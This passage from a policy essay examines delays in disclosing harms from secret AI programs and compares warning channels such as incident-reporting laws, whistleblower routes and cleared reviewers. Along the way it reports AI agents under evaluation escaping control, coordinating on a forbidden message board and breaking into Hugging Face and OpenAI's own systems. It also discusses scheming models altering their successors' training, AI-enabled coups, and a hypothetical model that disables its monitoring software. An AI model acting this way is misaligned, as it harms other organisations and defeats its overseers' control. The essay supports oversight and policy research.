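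The public learned this quickly. Axios' earlier *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos by April 21, so Warner probably spoke within a few months of the test. His statement was also much more specific than Senator Wyden's 2011 warning about the PATRIOT Act. In one sentence, Warner identified the model and the kind of danger without naming an affected system or describing a flaw. The people who could repair the systems presumably knew already, since intelligence agencies had taken part in the test, but Warner's statement also warned voters and other legislators, who could decide whether to require testing.

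### How company secrets come out

AI companies also keep secrets. An employee who talks about an unreleased model may lose his job or be sued, but he doesn't risk prosecution for leaking government secrets unless the information is classified.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. On August 26, at most eight weeks later, the independent AI evaluator METR published a detailed account of the attack, *Brief independent investigation*. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

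Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that by early September the incident was adding to the pressure on the White House to publish its framework. The news came out far faster than most of the government secrets compared earlier, but one quick disclosure doesn't show that companies are usually open. The agents had attacked another company, which could examine its own computers and had its own reasons to speak. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, fewer outsiders would have been able to find out.

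Reporters have also learned some of what companies keep internal. On November 24, Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, which reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more capable than their public ones, and have struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders expect to solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said new safety requirements might delay its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

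Outsiders can't check how dangerous these models are, but the report came while they were unreleased, when a warning could still affect what the companies did. It also points to a weakness in the government's framework. The 30 days count back from a planned release, and officials have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally for months, or decide never to release it, without triggering a review under the framework.

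### What is not known about state programs

No public evidence shows that the US government has secretly trained its own frontier model, but none rules it out. Agencies do use companies' models. In a June 5 memorandum on AI for national security, Trump directed agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum also requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable.

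The public doesn't know which models agencies run on classified networks, whether agencies have altered those models, or what the models can do there without a person's approval. It also doesn't know whether any of these systems has failed in a way that hurt someone. It can't tell whether officials have found a danger through the benchmark and decided not to reveal it.

The Pentagon has also refused to disclose more ordinary uses of AI. In September, Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announced a lawsuit on behalf of The War Horse, a nonprofit news organization that wants to know how senior military officials use generative AI tools.

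## Could disclosure after years warn of harm from a secret AI program?

Suppose a secret government AI program hurts people, and the public learns of it as slowly as it learned of the radiation experiments or the NSA's surveillance. A simple argument concludes that the news would come too late:

1. A warning can reduce a harm only if it arrives while someone can still act on it.
2. Secret harms have taken years or decades to become public.
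3. The abilities of AI systems change within months.
4. So the public would usually hear about harm from a secret AI program too late to prevent or reduce it.

The first step follows from the definition of an early warning. The second has some support from the nine American harms compared earlier, where the median delay before the first accurate report was 15 years. Good evidence supports the third. But the conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that when a technology changes quickly, people have little time to reduce the harm it does. This is true of only some harms.

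### How much AI changes during a delay

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

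Dividing a delay in months by 3.6 gives the number of doublings it covers. A four-year delay covers about 13 doublings, which would multiply the time horizon by roughly 10,000. The last column below applies the same calculation to a 27-hour task, counting 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| Delay | Example of a similar delay | Doublings | Time horizon at the end, if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
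| 3 months | A company's quick report on an incident | About 1 | 48 hours |
| 4 years | First report of the warrantless wiretapping | 13 | 139 years of work |
| 10 years | Some appeals to the classification appeals panel | 33 | 146 million years of work |
| 25 years | Automatic declassification | 83 | More than 10²³ years of work |

The longer figures only illustrate how poorly a 25-year wait for records suits AI. They aren't forecasts, because no trend doubles forever and nobody could time a person on a task that takes millions of years. A rule that opens records after 25 years rests on the assumption that the world will still resemble the one in the records, but AI has changed a lot in less than two years. In March 2025 the time horizon was about one hour. Someone who learned in November 2026 of an AI failure from March 2025 would have been reading about a much weaker system than those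 on sale by November.

The 13 doublings also don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The pace seems fairly reliable as a description of the tests. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a LessWrong user called ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

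*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam found that the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as Google's, and that OpenAI's real tasks were lengthening much more slowly than the forecasts he examined had predicted. But even if AI's usefulness doubled only once a year, it would increase sixteenfold in four years, so the mismatch between AI progress and disclosure that takes years doesn't depend on the exact rate.

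The public can also be slow to learn that the pace of AI progress has changed. In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how well 13 of its models predict unseen text from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' errors have fallen seven times as fast since about February as they did from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders got these figures about nine months after the acceleration began.

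### Which harms could a late warning still reduce?

Delay matters most when one AI system helps to build the next. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, most of them at the research group Apollo Research, describes a scenario in which a company automates its research with a model without realizing that it is "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Such a model might be able to alter the code used to train its successors. If a program trained a new model every six months with the previous one's help, a warning four years late would come eight models after the flaw, too late to fix the problem by shutting down the first model.

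A late warning would also do little to stop a seizure of power. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could use hidden AI to accumulate power until it threatened democratic institutions. Researchers at Forethought warned in 2025 that AI could help a few leaders stage a coup. Coups have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems could do much of their work and obey only the leaders. After a successful coup, people who learned the truth might have no power to act on it.

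The timing argument is much weaker for harms that build up slowly. Suppose an agency secretly uses AI to choose travelers for questioning, and the program would wrongly pick 1,000 people a year for ten years. If a newspaper exposes it after four years and the agency stops, 6,000 people avoid the harm. Disclosure still helps if the agency has replaced the AI model several times by then, as long as each new version makes the same mistake. Disclosure could also limit the harm from illegally collecting people's messages to train a model, because a court could stop the collection and order the agency to delete the data.

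Fast progress in AI can even shorten a harm. If an agency replaces a faulty model after six months, the harm stops whether or not anyone hears about it, unless the new model has the same fault.

People can still learn from old disclosures, though technical lessons may become outdated quickly. Successors to the hydrogen bombs of the early 1960s had similar weaknesses and stayed in service for years, so engineers could use what they learned from the Goldsboro crash. People may learn little about a 2030 AI model from a report on how a 2026 model failed. But a record showing that officials ignored their own testers would still be useful, because the same agency could do it again.

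### How soon might outsiders find out?

Some failures would be visible outside the program. If a secret AI system broke into the wrong hospital's computers, the hospital might notice within hours but not know who was responsible, just as families in Sverdlovsk couldn't easily check the official explanation for the deaths.

Outsiders might also find the same danger in a public model. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubted that one isolated group could get far ahead, because there would be a lot of competition. If competitors stay close behind a secret program, testers could discover a dangerous ability in a public model soon after the program develops it, but they still wouldn't learn what the government had done with its own model.

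Companies have usually revealed new abilities within months. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that the usual gap is three to nine months, or about one to two and a half doublings.

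Companies can also report failures fairly quickly. On July 19, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to the company's research systems. OpenAI might have kept quiet about a breach of its own systems, but by mid-November, less than four months later, it had published a short report, which dprkay (2026) shared in *dprkay's Shortform*.

But these examples may not tell us much about a state program. Companies announce models to sell them, and a secret program has no product to sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outside scrutiny pushes companies to fix problems with public models, whereas internal use gives outsiders no sign of such problems. Stix and colleagues also expect companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves, since a company whose AI can do research may gain more by using it than by selling access to rivals.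 The delays at companies could therefore grow too.

### Fewer people to leak

Leaks depend on people who know the secret, and Kokotajlo argues that fewer people would know the secrets of a company with artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. A company with AGI could continue its research with far fewer employees than earlier secret projects needed. He expects that only a few dozen people would have the job of checking whether the latest systems were trustworthy.

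Grimes's leak formula is unreliable, but it gives a rough sense of how much the number of insiders could matter. On his highest estimate of how often an insider exposes a secret, 5,000 insiders have about a 51% chance of exposing one within a year, while 50 insiders have about a 1% chance.

Security rules could further reduce the number of people who understand the whole program. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes secure government sites where few people can enter more than one working area, and argues that a national AI project would probably need even tighter security. Kokotajlo says a company's security staff would want to use AI to work out which employees might be leaking.

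Secrecy might not become so complete. A few dozen people who each understand a serious danger may be more likely to speak than thousands who each know a fragment. A large program would also be hard to hide entirely, because somebody has to build the data centers and supply their electricity. But the people who build a data center can know it exists without knowing what went wrong inside it.

AI systems might even report wrongdoing themselves, but the people they might report would be the ones deciding whether they should. According to Kokotajlo, one choice a project would have to make is whether its AI should always obey or should alert the government or the public if its operators seem corrupt.

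How soon any of this could happen depends on how much research AI takes over. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase.

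Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors on that update shortened their forecasts because of the report. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep the AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without the AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at 50%. If they are right, a failure that began today and stayed secret for four years would come out about three years after companies stopped needing human researchers.

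Tom Davidson of Forethought agrees that full automation now looks closer. But in *Updates from METR report* (2026), he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it. Naam's figures are another reason for caution about the 2027 date. For now, AI companies still employ many people who can speak out, and some told Axios in November that they feared their employers' unreleased models.

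### Warnings that stay inside government

A warning can work without reaching the public. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend two models within hours. Whether or not that was the right decision, it shows officials can act quickly on a danger they believe is real.

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, writes that the government and Anthropic had no agreed set of facts and made up the rules as they went. Anthropic disputed the order and said the trigger was a narrow way around its safeguards. Hersman worries that biological threats will be harder to handle, because the government and AI companies have no established channel for sharing information about them, and much of what officials know about how hostile groups seek biological weapons is highly classified.

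Hersman is mainly concerned with outsiders who misuse a company's AI. If the government's own program failed, officials would have to act against colleagues, or against a project the President had approved. Kokotajlo thinks the leaders of an AGI project would tell the President early for this reason. A President who already supported the project might treat a later whistleblower as a traitor. He might also lack the expertise to judge a technical warning, and hesitate to consult many outside scientists because each one could leak.

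Secret oversight of the NSA had mixed results, and officials sometimes took years to correct a program. A warning inside government can arrive in time, but only if it reaches someone with the authority and the will to stop the work.

### Should advanced AI be secret?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for tight state security. Aschenbrenner (2024) expects AI to automate AI research and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will decide military competition. He wants AI companies to protect their secrets as major defense projects do, instead of comparing their security with that of ordinary startups. He argues that waiting until AGI exists would be too late because companies are already developing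 the algorithms behind it.

He has a strong point about theft, since a government can't take back a stolen model. But securing a national project would be difficult. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines in detail how such a project could fail, based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals and AI executives.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that treating AI as a contest between nations helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes. That could happen if each government reads the other's secrecy as preparation for an attack. But the objection is hard to test, because rival governments would probably want powerful AI even if nobody had written about it that way.

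Aschenbrenner also trusts American institutions to keep a government project in check. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later look at his essays, quotes him as writing that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years". But they have often worked slowly. Congress took three years to pass a surveillance law after the telegram program became public, and two years to end the bulk collection of phone records after Snowden's leak. If Aschenbrenner is right about the speed of AI progress, more than a decade's worth of progress could happen during either delay.

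Some people oppose openness because they fear it would speed up a race. Kokotajlo used to agree, because he thought that announcing breakthroughs would make rivals work harder and that the winner might be whoever took the most risks. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also thinks secrecy leaves too few people to check for mistakes, and that outside researchers could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He isn't confident about all this.

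Kokotajlo's argument works better for China than for smaller rivals. A startup or a terrorist group can't spy as well as a major government, so publishing a method could help it a great deal. Kokotajlo accepts that openness carries this risk. He wants the public to know what companies' most powerful models can do and to be able to criticize decisions about them, but he doesn't want companies to release the files needed to run those models.

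METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can reveal some of this without revealing its methods. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, compared the public version with Anthropic's safety policy and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Readers learned this within weeks of the assessment, although they have to trust METR's judgment of the evidence they can't see.

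## What would bring a warning out sooner without giving away the secret?

METR published its conclusions about risk at Anthropic while the company kept most of the evidence private. A government can likewise publish a warning and keep most of the evidence behind it secret, because people often need to know very little of a secret to protect themselves.

Suppose an intelligence agency adapts a company's AI model to break into foreign computers. In a test, the model switches off the software that monitors it because the monitoring slows it down. Thousands of businesses use the same underlying model. The agency has good reason to hide its targets, its methods and perhaps the whole program. But the businesses need to know only that the model may disable monitoring software, and the company needs enough technical detail to fix it.

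### Unclassified summaries

The simplest approach is to write the warning along with the secret report. Intelligence analysts already do this for some readers by putting a less sensitive version of their findings in a separate passage, called a tearline, that others can detach and share more widely. Congress can also require an unclassified report with a classified annex, as it did for the inspectors general who investigated STELLARWIND. Their short public account came out almost six years before the full report.

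The main weakness of a public summary is that the people keeping the secret usually write it. In October 2002 the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the doubts in the classified estimate behind it. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version made the agencies sound more certain than they were.

E.O. 14409, the June 2026 order that created a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, doesn't call for a summary. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. She accepts that an adversary could use the test to work out which attacks the government can't detect, but that is a weak reason to hide that a model did something dangerous.

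Security officials could object that even one sentence may reveal a program. If the model disables monitoring only after someone has modified it for hacking, foreign spies who read the warning will learn that somebody has done so. Criminals may also learn what to try before the company has a fix.

### Rapid declassification before the invasion of Ukraine

Senior officials can also choose to declassify information quickly. In late 2021, American intelligence agencies saw Russia preparing to invade Ukraine, and the Biden administration began publishing some of their findings. On December 3 The Washington Post reported on an unclassified intelligence document with satellite photographs and an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. On February 3 officials said that Russia might film a staged attack as a pretext for war. Russia invaded on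 February 24, 83 days after the Post's story.

The disclosures gave allies time to prepare sanctions and made Russia's pretexts harder to believe, though they didn't prevent the invasion. They also showed how hard it is to persuade people without evidence. When a reporter asked for proof of the film plot, the State Department's spokesman pointed to the statement he had just made. Many Europeans remembered the false intelligence about Iraq, and French intelligence thought an invasion unlikely.

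The usual objection is that if a government reads its plans in a newspaper, it will look for the source. American officials tried to limit that risk by not explaining how they knew about the plans. The public can't tell whether they still lost sources.

For a secret AI program, the bigger obstacle is that officials may lack a motive to disclose. The 2022 disclosures embarrassed Russia, but officials in the hypothetical agency would be publishing their own failure. They could refuse without breaking any rule, because even the emergency power to share secrets when lives are in danger is discretionary.

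### Telling the software's maker

When an agency finds a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can report the flaw or keep it for spying. American agencies make that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules the White House published in November 2017, the agency submits the flaw for review, and other agencies have five business days to respond. If they disagree, they have seven more to reach agreement before the matter goes to a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies, which can decide by majority vote. If the decision is to disclose, the maker should be told within seven business days if possible. The maker could therefore learn of an uncontested flaw in under three weeks.

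The public learns little about the flaws that agencies keep secret. An unclassified report for 2023 gave the number of flaws the government had disclosed (39, including ten it had first reviewed in earlier years) but not the number it still kept secret.

EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years, and former officials described the intelligence it produced as extraordinary. Then a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. The group published the tool a month later. On May 12, attackers whom the United States later linked to North Korea used it to spread WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries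 and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England.

The patch came out 59 days before the attack and protected everyone who had installed it. An earlier warning would have given hospitals more time, though some would probably still have been running unpatched computers. Security officials argue that if they disclosed every flaw, they would lose intelligence that can stop attacks, while rival governments kept hoarding flaws of their own. The argument is serious, but outsiders can't weigh it because the benefits of keeping flaws secret are classified.

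The process would probably work for ordinary software flaws that an AI system discovers, although AI could find more of them than a board that normally meets monthly can discuss. It's less clear whether a model's tendency to disable its monitor would count as a software flaw. The rules also allow exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with foreign partners. The text of E.O. 14409 in the Federal Register contains no rule on when the NSA may keep a flaw secret.

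Hersman proposes an "AI threat fusion center" to share threat information between the government and AI companies. Such a center could pass on the invented agency's warning to the company, but the agency would still have to send it.

### State incident-reporting laws

Three states have passed laws that require AI companies to report the most serious incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The deadlines and recipients below come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a summary of New York's RAISE Act by the insurance publisher IRMI, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

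| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
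| Yearly anonymized report | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

All three laws give a company 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large companies must also regularly send summaries to the state of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could alert officials to a model the public has never seen, but they are confidential. Before SB 53 passed, lawmakers removed a requirement to publish the internal assessments, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

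California and New York exempt individual incident reports from public records requests. California's legislators reasoned that the details could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Security officials would probably agree, and might add that a state office holding many such reports would attract foreign spies.

The laws also cover very few incidents. In California, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

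OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but California's law did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes that also fell outside the law, and OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen it, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. Even under a broader law, a report might have come late, because the 15-day deadline starts only when the company discovers an incident. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, according to KQED.

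The state has since tried to get more information through the courts. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, which had allegedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of refusing to give details. OpenAI answered that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations.

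None of these laws is likely to reveal a failure in classified federal work. California excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois's definition is "virtually identical", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

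California's exclusion has a gap, because SB 53 separately requires a report when a company loses control of a model and someone is hurt, and that provision doesn't mention catastrophic risk. A company might therefore have to report a fatal accident during federal work. But the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and the company couldn't lawfully send classified details to state employees without clearances. The state laws may also not remain in their present form. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

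### Outsiders with clearances

An independent reviewer with a clearance can read the evidence and tell others how serious the danger is. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, does this for nuclear weapons plants. Its staff at the plants have written short, public weekly reports on safety problems. A report might describe a faulty fire alarm without revealing how a warhead works. The board can only make recommendations, and in 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting its access to information. Congress later countered the order by law.

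E.O. 14409 provides for nothing similar. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The October proposal would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers have secure buildings and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the AI companies they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. According to the proposal, the extra review would take a manageable amount of time and money.

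The centers would be more independent of AI companies than of the government, since the Pentagon pays for much of their work. The proposal covers company models that the government tests, not systems an agency builds for itself, and it wouldn't give assessors the right to warn the public. Extending it to secret programs would help most if assessors could send their findings to Congress without the agency's permission.

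Clearances are another bottleneck. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, O'Brien recommends a reserve of AI experts who already have clearances and could help in an emergency. He also wants the NSA to consider models that companies never plan to release. His colleague Theo Bearman doubts that government evaluators alone can keep up with the number of new models.

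Security officials can reasonably object that each additional reader might leak what they read, as Edward Snowden, a contractor with a clearance, did. But a few reviewers can see the test results without learning which foreign computers the agency is attacking.

### Employees who report a danger

An intelligence employee or contractor can lawfully report a classified problem without waiting for a reviewer. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 and later laws, the employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't pass it on, the employee can approach the committees directly after giving notice and getting instructions for doing so securely.

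By law, a credible complaint should reach Congress within 21 days, but one in 2019 took 44. An intelligence employee filed it on August 12, about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found it credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after Justice Department lawyers concluded that it wasn't legally an "urgent concern." The congressional intelligence committees received it on September 25, after the dispute had become public. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

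The law forbids agencies to punish employees for using these channels, including by revoking their clearances. But employees generally have to seek help from inspectors general and other executive branch officials instead of a court. The law also doesn't protect someone who gives classified information to a newspaper, even if the official channels fail.

AI company employees have separate protections in some states. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and the legislature's analysis confirms that lawmakers removed contractors. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's RAISE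 Act has none. An employee on a classified project would have to report to a federal official with the right clearance, because the state attorney general's staff may not have it.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide who report dangers to federal officials or Congress. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. The bill would help a company engineer who noticed the fault in the invented agency's model, but it wouldn't let the engineer publish classified information.

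Security officials worry that an employee who sees only part of a program may mistake lawful work for abuse and reveal secrets while reporting it. Sending complaints through an inspector general reduces both risks, but the warning may then reach only a few members of Congress, who can't repeat it.

### Who can stop a warning?

| Channel | Speed | Who hears | What stays secret | Who can block it |
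|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | Same day, if written with the report | Congress or the public | Sources, methods and technical details | The agency that writes it |
| Rapid declassification | Days or weeks | The public | How officials know | The President or intelligence officials |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Weeks if agencies agree, years if they keep the flaw | The software's maker, then its users | How agencies found and used the flaw | The agency that found it, or the review board |
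| State incident reports | 24 hours to 15 days | State officials | Almost everything except yearly totals | The company, or the terms of a federal contract |
| Cleared reviewers | No fixed time | Agencies, and others if the rules allow | The evidence | The agency that controls access and publication |
| Employee complaints | 21 days by law, 44 in the 2019 case | Inspectors general and congressional committees | The whole report | An inspector general or agency head, at least for a time |

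The invented agency could protect the most people by telling the company first, giving it a short time to prepare a fix, and then publishing the one-sentence warning. This would answer the objection that a warning helps criminals, but not the fear that the warning would expose the program.

Congress could require the agency to publish the warning, without the secret, within a fixed number of days unless the agency's head signed a refusal and sent it to the intelligence committees with the full report. Legislators would then at least know that a warning existed and who had stopped it. But there would need to be some consequence for missing the new deadline, as the delayed surveillance court opinion shows.
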